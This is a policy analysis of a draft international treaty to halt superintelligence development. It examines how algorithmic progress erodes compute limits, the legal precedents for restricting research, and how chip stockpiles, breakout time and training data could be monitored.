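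Catch-up progress is fast partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The usual estimates count only the small model's computation. Epoch AI points out that distillation does not help anyone reach capabilities that no model yet has. Under a ban, developers could still distil existing models, but they would have no new, stronger ones to copy. MIRI's figures may therefore be a fair guide to how soon small runs could match today's best models, but they probably underestimate how long small runs would take to surpass those models.

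The estimates still differ widely. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of a 10-times gain per year, with a range of 2 to 50, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found in October that sources still disagreed by a factor of ten. It combined four of them into an estimate of about 2.5 times a year, but that figure mainly concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

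### How quickly a fixed limit wears away

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the computation needed for a fixed level of capability after n years is:

C(n) = 10²⁴ / gⁿ

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall by the same factor each year to hold capability constant. It would reach the monitoring level of 10²² FLOP after ln 100 / ln g years.

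| Yearly gain | Source of the figure | Years until 10²² FLOP matches today's 10²⁴ | Ceiling needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 10²¹ FLOP |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

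After that point, a developer could train a model as capable as the largest the treaty now allows without telling anyone. The limit on unmonitored chips would also become less effective. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, one H100 could do the work that takes 16 today after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and do not think it would be right to try.

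The parties could instead leave research unrestricted and lower the ceiling on training runs every year. Lawful developers would lose little, since better methods would let them train the same model in a smaller run. But this would work for a few years at most. Even at the slowest rate in the table, within about four years inspectors would have to find forbidden runs that 16 chips can finish in a week.

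The table assumes that progress would continue at its past rate under a ban, which is doubtful. Tadepalli reports that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, and assumes that each improvement takes more research effort than the last. If that assumption is right, freezing the number of researchers would slow progress. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort devoted to frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Progress would then be much slower, but only if the ban covered research.

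### Discoveries that needed only a few chips

Limits on chips would also slow the search for better algorithms if that research needed large amounts of computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this using 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft treaty, added up the computation used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

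Half of the innovations took no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Nine took almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model. The original transformer experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

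Scher's figures also show that inspectors who watched only chips under the MIRI draft would have missed 24 of the 36 methods when they first appeared. For each of the 24, all the experiments in the original paper together used less than 10²² FLOP, so every run would have been too small to report. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "small enough to be effectively undetectable".

The finding Scher cites, that about half the innovations needed fewer than eight H100s, is less secure. Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 innovations, and 13 of those used fewer than eight H100s. Of the 13 without hardware figures, ten used more than 10²² FLOP. Several used around 10²³, which would take eight H100s about five months at the speeds the MIRI draft assumes. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the amount used grew about 2.5 times a year, and seven of the eight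 dating from 2024 used more than 10²² FLOP.

That trend may reflect what companies can afford more than what the research requires. Barnett notes that researchers with fewer chips would run smaller tests and stop failing ones sooner. But he counted only published experiments, which leaves out many failures and most of the later work to confirm that a method works in larger models.

DeepSeek is the usual example of progress with limited chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), it trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million hours on H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on H100s for a model that performed no better. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the figures leave out its earlier experiments. Barnett estimates that DeepSeek used more than 10²³ FLOP to develop each of three methods behind the model. Experiments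 of that size would be harder for a secret project to hide.

### Gains that grow with scale

The figure of 7.2 for the transformer that Scher and colleagues quote comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites the same paper for a gain of 60 times, and its own estimate is about 77 times. Some methods save more computation in larger training runs, so a single number for such a method means little without the size of the run.

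Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in language model efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 estimate implies. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer one at a time with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the improvements together reduced computation by a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 that multiplying them would give. If eleven laboratories each found a ten per cent saving, combining the savings would therefore probably give less than the threefold gain that multiplication suggests.

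Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of many sizes alongside LSTMs, the design that most language researchers had used before. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, gave the transformer an advantage of about 350 times. DeepMind's Chinchilla finding, which changed how developers divide computation between model size and data, added another factor of 3.7. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two advances account for 88 per cent of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct.

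This matters for a ban because much of the measured progress may have come from companies using transformers in ever larger runs, and a ceiling would stop runs from growing. The remaining improvements in the reconstruction add up to only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, or about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a run at the ceiling would take more than 50 years to fall to the monitoring level.

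That is probably far too optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues tested models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extrapolated their curves by several orders of magnitude. They did not test better training data, which Epoch AI's newsletter suggests may account for most of the gains, and they left out post-training. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

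The study also strengthens another argument for restricting research, which is that algorithms could improve suddenly and with little warning. Scher and colleagues worry about such jumps as well as steady progress. If someone found a successor to the transformer that was again 77 times more efficient, a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today, and the ceiling would lose nearly all its effect at once.

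A major new method may look unimpressive in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some could do worse than existing methods on a few chips and outperform them only in large runs. A reviewer who saw only the small test would probably approve the method, but a violator with the same few chips would not know it was better either. They would need a larger run to find out, so chip monitoring is more useful for catching the confirmation of a major method than its discovery.

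A University of Chicago team reached a similar conclusion in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, writing that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. The transformer does not fit this view well, since its inventors showed on one machine that it beat competing models at translation, though nobody knew then how much better it would become at scale.

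### Sorting five kinds of research

An optimiser is the rule that updates a model's parameters during training. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, took under 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, by Barnett's estimate, and its formula fits on a few lines. Gundlach and colleagues found that a better optimiser cut the compute needed for training by less than a factor of two, and by about the same proportion at every scale they tested. A new optimiser like that would be equal to about seven months of progress at the historical rate. Optimisers work on almost any neural network, so it would also help a hospital train a model to read X-rays, and testing it only on X-rays would not make it a narrow application.

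Work that makes a finished model run faster is usually less worrying. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges how a chip reads its memory so that the same calculation finishes sooner. The number of operations stays the same, so FlashAttention does not weaken a limit set in FLOP. It lets 16 unmonitored chips do more in a week, but only up to their rated speed, so chips already running at half speed could at most double their output. A method that needs fewer operations per answer is more worrying, because reinforcement learning has a model attempt problems many times, and the method would let this training use less compute. Tadepalli adds that such a method would let the same chips run more AI systems doing research.

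Theory papers need no chips. Most explain results that engineers already have, but some contain a usable method. The Chinchilla finding is that as computation grows, a model's parameters and its training data should increase in equal proportion. DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP of experiments to establish this, but someone could in principle have derived it on paper. The result would have been just as useful to a developer, and inspectors would have had nothing to detect.

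Decentralised training, which links many sites through ordinary internet connections, would threaten a ban mainly by making inspection harder. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each, all too small for the MIRI draft to monitor, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they lost no time to communication. Related methods are harder to classify when they have a good purpose, such as letting hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patients' records.

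Research on approaches to AI that do not train large neural networks is the hardest to classify. Scher and colleagues expect that research restrictions may eventually have to cover these approaches, because they might need far less computation. But nobody knows which approach might succeed. Neural networks were out of favour for long periods before 2012, and a regulator in the 1990s might easily have ignored them. A ban on every alternative would cover much of computer science and some of neuroscience.

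### Objections, precedents and the drafters' reply

Free speech is the most obvious legal objection in the United States, and the 1979 case against *The Progressive* supports both sides. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from unclassified documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. Judge Robert Warren agreed that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he barred publication because he thought it could help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner. This reasoning is close to the MIRI draft's ban on work that materially advances towards superintelligence. The government dropped the case six months later, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information.

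No court has struck down the "born secret" rule on nuclear data in the 80 years since Congress passed it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets officials order private inventors to keep patent applications secret. But when Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, he thought the harm could be immediate and irreparable. This would be much harder to prove about a paper on optimisers, which would be one small step among hundreds.

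Encryption is a closer parallel, because it is also mathematics that anyone with a computer can use. Until the mid-1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and researchers needed a licence to send it abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own code. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that code is speech, and an appeals court in another case agreed in 2000. By then the government had relaxed most of its rules, so the Supreme Court never decided the question.

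The rules on encryption also worked badly. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread around the world in 1991, and investigators pursued him for three years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which could be legally exported although a disk with the same text could not. An AI method that fits on a page would be just as easy to pass on. The rules also led companies to sell foreigners deliberately weakened software, which harmed users long afterwards. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak version.

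The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges its parties to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". China has ratified it, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. Germany's constitution protects research and teaching directly. These rights have limits, and most governments already restrict some experiments, such as those on people or dangerous pathogens. But those rules mostly restrict what scientists do to people and materials, whereas a ban on algorithmic research would restrict what they may find out, for which the main precedent is the nuclear rules.

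Scher and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, since a treaty without research limits would eventually have to monitor home computers or fail. They expect the restrictions to do negligible damage outside AI but admit these may have to be fairly broad within it. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments would have to weigh the drafters' argument against slower progress in medicine and other fields, because most efficiency gains help every kind of AI.

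Scher's count covers only people who could advance the frontier. Students and engineers who write about training methods would also have to know which results they could not publish. In 1954 Congress loosened its nuclear law to let private companies build reactors, and officials gradually released much of the data the companies needed. An AI treaty could similarly start with strict rules and relax them as the technical body learned which methods were harmless.

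A ban does not need to recall knowledge that has already spread, because negotiators can set the ceiling with known methods in mind. Those include transformers, scaling laws and most of the methods in Barnett's list. Secret methods are a bigger problem. If a company had private techniques ten times better than the published ones when the ban began, the ceiling would be ten times too high for anyone who knew them, including former employees. The treaty would therefore have to require companies to disclose their methods to the technical body.

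Restricting new discoveries also has a poor record when only some researchers have to comply. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the basis of public-key cryptography by 1973 and kept it secret, but American academics began publishing the same idea in 1976. A worldwide ban would in principle avoid this weakness by covering all researchers, but it would depend on every government enforcing the rules against its own scientists.

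The evidence on scale suggests a compromise in which the treaty covers only methods that bring very large gains or help developers avoid inspection. This would be enough if algorithms improve slowly once training runs stop growing. If Epoch AI's guess of tenfold progress a year held even under a limit on run size, the narrow rule would fail within a few years. Nobody can know how fast algorithms would improve under a limit without measuring it, so a treaty could begin with the narrow rule and widen it if small permitted models improved too quickly.

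### Rulings on algorithmic research

| Research | Purpose test | List in Article VIII | Threshold of 10²² FLOP | Effects test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | Lawful unless meant for a banned run | Restricted if the saving is "dramatic" | Lawful in small tests | Review if early tests show a large saving |
| Inference speed-up | Lawful | Probably lawful | Lawful | Lawful unless it also makes training much cheaper |
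| Theory paper | Lawful | Unclear | Lawful | Lawful unless it contains a powerful new method |
| Decentralised training | Depends on the user | Restricted if it allows ASI development outside monitored sites | Lawful in small tests | Restricted if it works over ordinary connections |
| Another AI paradigm | Unlawful if the aim is ASI | Not clearly covered | Usually lawful | Lawful until it shows broad abilities |

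Under a purpose test, a university statistics department could lawfully develop an optimiser, while a company that openly wanted to build ASI might not be allowed to develop the same one, even though anyone could use it in both cases. The test works best for decentralised training, because investigators could ask why a developer needed to avoid large data centres.

Article VIII's list also covers decentralised training well, for the same reason. It covers the optimiser too, though what counts as "dramatic" is disputed. It is weakest on research into another paradigm, which it covers only if the article's general wording about advancing towards ASI applies to work outside the listed categories.

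A compute threshold would permit nearly all of this research. Lowering it would not help much, because a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's list needed almost no computation and a theory paper needs none. Thresholds are still useful later, when someone wants to confirm a promising method in a larger model.

An effects test targets the danger most directly, but a small experiment may not reveal the effect. The technical body could solve this by testing promising methods itself at larger scale in a monitored facility. The body would then hold the most dangerous results in the field, and the governments that supplied its staff would have to trust one another not to take those results for their own use.

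## Stockpiling AI chips

AI chips are physical objects that take specialised factories to make and a lot of electricity to run, whereas a new training method can fit on a page. Inspectors can count chips, as they count fuel rods in a reactor, so the nuclear rule on stockpiles is a natural place to start.

That rule is permissive. In 1968 William Foster told the US Senate that "neither uranium enrichment nor the stockpiling of fissionable material" for a peaceful programme would violate Article II of the NPT, as long as both were under safeguards. He also accepted safeguarded research on plutonium metal, the form used in bombs, and set no limit on the size of a stock. Arms Control Wonk prints the passage, which also appears in Mohamed Shaker's history of the treaty. This was only the American interpretation, but people still consult it. The Congressional Research Service (2009) reprinted Foster's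 remarks as an appendix to a report on whether Iran had broken the treaty.

The weakness of Foster's rule is that a state can build up a stock under inspection and then use it for a bomb. A paper published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) calls this "safeguarded proliferation" and gives the example of Iran, which had to put a secret programme under safeguards and then claimed a right to every part of the fuel cycle. The 2015 deal went further than Foster's rule by capping Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb.

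### How far chips resemble reactor fuel

The case for allowing the use of AI chips is at least as strong as it is for enriched uranium. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which it used to develop models and serve around a billion people. Epoch AI's best guess is that about 16 million were running worldwide at that time, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them. A ban on owning chips would shut down AI services that people already use, most of which run on machines that have never trained a leading model.

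Chips are also easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units, often with serial numbers, while plutonium moves through a processing plant as liquid and powder. If a plant separated eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within one per cent, 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs, could go missing within the margin of error.

But chips are much easier to misuse than reactor fuel. The fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, and inspectors can watch the centrifuges. The owner of a chip that answers customers' questions can switch it to training a model the same day by loading different software. The main physical obstacle is the network, because training with 2025 methods needs far more traffic between chips than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest connecting chips with slow cables that make large training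 runs impractical. This would be the nearest equivalent to keeping uranium at a low level of enrichment, since an owner would have to rewire the building to cheat. It would become less effective as researchers found ways to train with less communication.

### Declaration, tracking and verification

Article V of the MIRI draft keeps chips lawful but requires large groups of them to be declared. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, governments must find every such cluster, move it into a declared facility and submit a register, which they must then update at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips. A large data centre can stay where it is and admit inspectors, but a firm with 40 chips might have to send them to a bigger site and use them remotely.

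Several smaller rules keep chips from going uncounted. Governments must give 14 days' notice of any AI chip transfer and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, because someone might repair them. Governments may not split a cluster to get under the limit.

Under Article VI, monitors also track new chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and any factory they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking machines need both US and Chinese consent, because a chip lasts only a few years, while a factory can supply a country long after that country has left the agreement.

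Under Article VII, which governs chip use, inspectors may work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun an operator's declared work to check that the results match. If these methods cannot give enough assurance about what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, which is stricter than Foster's rule. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, which Scher and colleagues admit might look unfair to other members.

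The draft would also reverse much of American export policy. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It rates chips by "total processing performance", the same measure the MIRI draft uses to define an H100-equivalent. Since 2023 the restrictions have covered chips that score at least 4,800, about 30 per cent of an H100's score. President Trump loosened this policy in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Under the draft, a Chinese company could expect approval to buy almost any AI chip, while the United States could still veto sales of chipmaking machines. American officials who regard the chip controls as their main advantage over China would see this as a large concession.

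Smuggling complicates the first count because the owners of smuggled chips have already hidden them from one government. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably reached China illegally by late 2025.

### Why the line is at 16

Scher and colleagues chose 16 as the threshold partly because it fits the draft's limits on training, since a cluster of that size would take years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. They also considered cost. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the threshold. The definition also treats separate machines as one cluster if the connection between them exceeds 25 gigabits a second. Home internet is slower than that, so neighbours with powerful computers would not accidentally count as a cluster.

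The third reason is that smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find a site with 100,000 chips easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and they think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They already call a limit of 16 "challenging", but add that the technical body might have to lower it to 8.

Article V of the treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but the implementation plan in the same document allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Either the 120-day deadline is unrealistic or governments would be in breach for most of the first two years.

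The threshold would also cover some owners who have nothing to do with AI. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has about a third of an H100's total processing performance. A gaming café or an animation studio with 48 of them would own a covered cluster, because the draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware that someone could repurpose for AI. The technical body would probably exempt such businesses, but it would have to find and assess them first.

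Decentralised training is a more serious weakness. If developers can train a model across many clusters that are each below the threshold, inspectors will have to monitor those clusters too, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns. The MIRI draft would treat them as one cluster, because its definition covers chips "networked to perform workloads together" however slow the connection. Inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were connected. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that with low-communication methods, each site's power and bandwidth use can look like ordinary computing.

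Article V lets people keep small sets of AI chips outside declared facilities, but Article VI requires monitors to track all newly produced chips until they are installed in a declared cluster. Read literally, Article VI leaves no new chips for small private owners, so the number of unmonitored chips would fall as old ones wore out. The drafters may not have intended this, and universities would object.

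### Calculating breakout time

Breakout time is the time a party would need to build the prohibited system after deciding to break or leave the agreement. For the training run itself, the calculation is:

T = F / (N × s × u)

F is the number of FLOP the run needs, N is the number of chips, s is the speed of one chip, and u is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. For an H100, s is 989 trillion FLOP a second in the sixteen-bit format FP16. At 50 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 5.6 hours and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025, in about 117 days.

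| H100-equivalents in one cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 117 days |
| 1.4 million | 24 minutes | 8.4 days |

Scher and colleagues' figure of two years for 16 chips is half as long because they assume the faster eight-bit format. Real runs would often be slower than the table suggests. At 15 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips would need about 19 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

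The last row of the table is close to the largest sites today. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. In November it was no longer the largest by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. But chips differ in efficiency, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still lists Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity. It estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. That is about 98,000 H100-equivalents if the projection for Colossus 2 was right, which is close to the table's 100,000 row.

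The main uncertainty in the formula is F. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, or whether any amount would be enough with present methods. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would break the treaty, but companies have already trained many models with more than that. The time to 10²⁴ FLOP therefore measures how quickly a party could commit a violation, which is probably much sooner than it could build anything catastrophic. Better algorithms would reduce F, and if they kept improving threefold a year, the 117 days would fall to 39 after one year. The formula also leaves out the time for experiments, data preparation and post-training, though a careful violator could do much of that work beforehand.

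### Comparison with the IAEA's significant quantity

The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections around "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. The shortest estimate is seven to ten days, for plutonium metal, and the longest is three to twelve months, for low-enriched uranium. Judged by the time needed, 100,000 chips intended for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP resemble low-enriched uranium, and a site the size of Colossus 2 resembles plutonium metal.

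A treaty could similarly define a significant quantity of chips. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of fresh plutonium within a month. About 780 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and 64 could do it in a year. A threshold of 16 chips is cautious by comparison, which leaves some room for hidden chips and better algorithms. But this quantity would need frequent revision. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed to do the work in a month would fall from 780 to about 87 after two years.

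### Production caps and a shrinking margin

Chip factories would keep running under the MIRI draft, so the stock of AI chips could keep growing, whereas a stock of uranium under inspection need not. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for three years, breakout time at the largest site would fall by a factor of about 35, even without better algorithms.

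In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how continued growth in computing power could undermine a pause. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop advancing, but total computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, while one that cheated after two years would need 5.7 months. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time, so monitoring must become more intensive and expensive as the pause continues. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring outweighs the benefits of cooperation after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the beginning.

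Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, but the point is fairly robust because a longer pause with more chips leaves less time to respond to a violation. This is a good reason for the last paragraph of Article VI, which lets the Executive Council cap yearly production of AI chips. The cap should let members replace old chips and expand modestly, but not stockpile for a rapid breakout after leaving the treaty.

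Under the provision, the Council "may" set a cap but does not have to, so production would continue without a limit if either the United States or China refused. The cap would also apply to the production of chips rather than computing capacity, so members could stay within it while making each chip faster. Article VIII's restrictions on chip design would slow this, but companies could still switch production to the best designs that existed when the treaty began.

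Breakout also depends on the terms for leaving. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must send its clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable. Finke (2026) addresses a different danger in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommending only four months' notice because builders have completed one frontier data centre in about that time and members might need to respond to an outsider building one. If a state already has 100,000 chips, the notice period matters much less than whether it gives them up, and a government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to do so.

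### Destroying chips or halting production

Reducing the number of chips is the surest way to lengthen breakout time. If governments destroyed the existing stock and shut down the supply chain, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. Other countries would almost certainly notice the factories.

Scher and colleagues rejected this option because they think governments can track chips and verify their use, so the extra time does not clearly justify losing every AI service. They also wanted a treaty that governments might accept. A halt to new production alone would make chips less likely to disappear on their way from the factory, but inspectors would still have to check that factories had not restarted. They keep it as a fallback in case monitoring fails. Since AI chips usually last only a few years, a long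 halt would eventually have much the same effect as destroying them.

This reasoning depends on governments being able to act in time. That is doubtful for hidden clusters, because the draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and 100,000 chips need less than six hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The reasoning is more convincing for declared sites, where inspectors are already present and may be able to switch chips off remotely. A much larger and more dangerous run would also take longer, such as eight days at a site like Colossus 2. That might be enough time for inspectors to raise the alarm, but it is very little for two rival governments to agree on a response.

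Capping the total stock would not be much of a compromise. To keep a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at least six months away, a country could have no more than about 65,000 H100-equivalents that it could link together. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. That is probably more than 11 million H100-equivalents, and the companies would have to give up over 99 per cent of them.

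Making the chips harder to use for a breakout would cost less. Besides slow cables, Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They cite an estimate that secure controls of this kind would take two to five years to develop, and they saw little progress in 2025. Until such controls exist, governments would have to either trust inspectors or turn chips off.

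### Rulings on chip stockpiles

Under a purpose test, a stockpile is lawful if its owner has a credible civilian use for it, so a cloud company with millions of customers would pass easily. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* lists nuclear warning signs that would also count against a chip owner, including front companies, forged documents and a programme with "little coherence for peaceful purposes". Idle chips would be weak evidence of a prohibited purpose because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running. The test also works badly for chips because an owner can change their purpose without leaving a trace, as Acton argued about nuclear programmes.

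The MIRI draft allows companies to own AI chips but prohibits hiding or misusing them, roughly as the Chemical Weapons Convention treats its scheduled chemicals. A company could lawfully own a million chips but would violate Article VIII if it designed a better one.

Under a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, anyone who owns more must report their chips and accept inspection, while anyone who owns 16 or fewer has nothing to declare. The threshold doesn't limit how many chips a declared owner may hold. Foster's rule also lacked an upper limit.

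An effects test would treat a stockpile as preparation if it cut breakout time below the time other governments need to detect and stop a violation. Officials can estimate a stockpile's effect on breakout time with arithmetic, which they cannot do for a new algorithm. If a hospital group bought 500 chips for a declared site, its country's breakout time would hardly change, so the purchase would be lawful. An extension that doubled the country's largest cluster would halve breakout time, and the technical body should refuse it unless the owner accepted network limits that prevented the new chips from being used with the existing ones in a single training run.

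## Training data and agent scaffolding

Developers can also make AI systems more capable without buying chips or inventing a training algorithm, either by giving a model better training data or by building software around a finished model that helps it use what it has learnt. Ordinary software companies do both, often with very few chips, so a ban that relied on counting chips and operations would miss much of this work.

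### How developers make training data

To build a pre-training dataset, developers download a large part of the public web and add books, computer code and material they have licensed. Much of the web is spam or repetition, so they filter it. Software removes duplicates, and a small classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good.

DataComp-LM, a large 2024 research project, compared methods of filtering training data. One of its best classifiers favoured pages that resembled answers in a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The resulting model scored 6.6 percentage points higher on the MMLU exam than the previous best model with openly available training data, and took 40 per cent less computation to train. The two models differed in other ways too, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

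Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training. A common method is to have a model rewrite web pages as textbook passages or as questions with answers. DatologyAI reported in August 2025 that its rewritten text made training up to 7.7 times faster than ordinary web text did. That would equal almost two years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate. But the company sells this kind of service, tested only small models, and was reporting its best result.

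Experts write training examples that the web lacks. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write prompts. Companies seldom publish how much such examples help, but Muennighoff and colleagues tested a small, well-chosen set in an academic experiment the same year. They collected 59,000 questions, had one of Google's models write out its reasoning on each, and selected 1,000 for difficulty and variety, then trained an openly available model on them.

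Before this training, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and afterwards it solved 15. When the team instead trained it on 1,000 questions chosen at random, it solved 11. The difference between 15 and 11 could easily be luck, but the improvement from 8 to 15 is less likely to be, and the model also improved on other tests. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the number of chips that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep outside monitored sites. Even with the chips running at full speed, the training would have used only about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a four-hundredth of the monitoring level.

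Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of material, called an environment, which contains a task, a place to work on it and an automatic check of the result. In a programming environment, for example, the model might receive a copy of a program with a bug, a command line, and a set of tests that pass only when the bug is gone. Nobody has to write the solution, because the model learns from its own successful attempts and can find methods that its developers did not know.

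DeepSeek published the best-known measurement in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using problems whose answers software could check. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent. DeepSeek later reported that the run took about 101,000 chip-hours. At the speeds that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, that is roughly 2 to 7 × 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft would require approval for such a run but would not forbid it, because its ceiling for post-training is 10²³ FLOP. The gain also depended on the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, which took far more computation to train but is now free to download.

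Companies now buy environments from specialist suppliers. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year. Scher says AI companies should protect high-quality environments from theft, along with their secret algorithms.

### How the MIRI draft treats data

Article II of the MIRI draft includes "data curation" and "data generation" among the "methods used to create frontier models". The articles that restrict training and research use other words, which limits the definition's effect. Article IV refers to "AI techniques" and Article VIII to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". A lawyer could argue that both terms cover data methods, but a company that hired chemists to write 10,000 worked problems would have better data without having improved any method.

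Inspectors look at training data only for runs above the monitoring level, which excludes the 26-minute run. The technical body must log its access and prevent copying, because the data may include patients' records or trade secrets. It can refuse a run if the developer shows it too little of the data.

The draft also leaves out the computation used to make training data. A company could run an existing model for a year to write a trillion words of synthetic text, and none of that computation would count towards the limits, because running a model does not change its parameters. An AI treaty should adopt the European Commission's rule on private synthetic data, which would count it. Otherwise, developers could shift much of the computation for a forbidden run into generating data.

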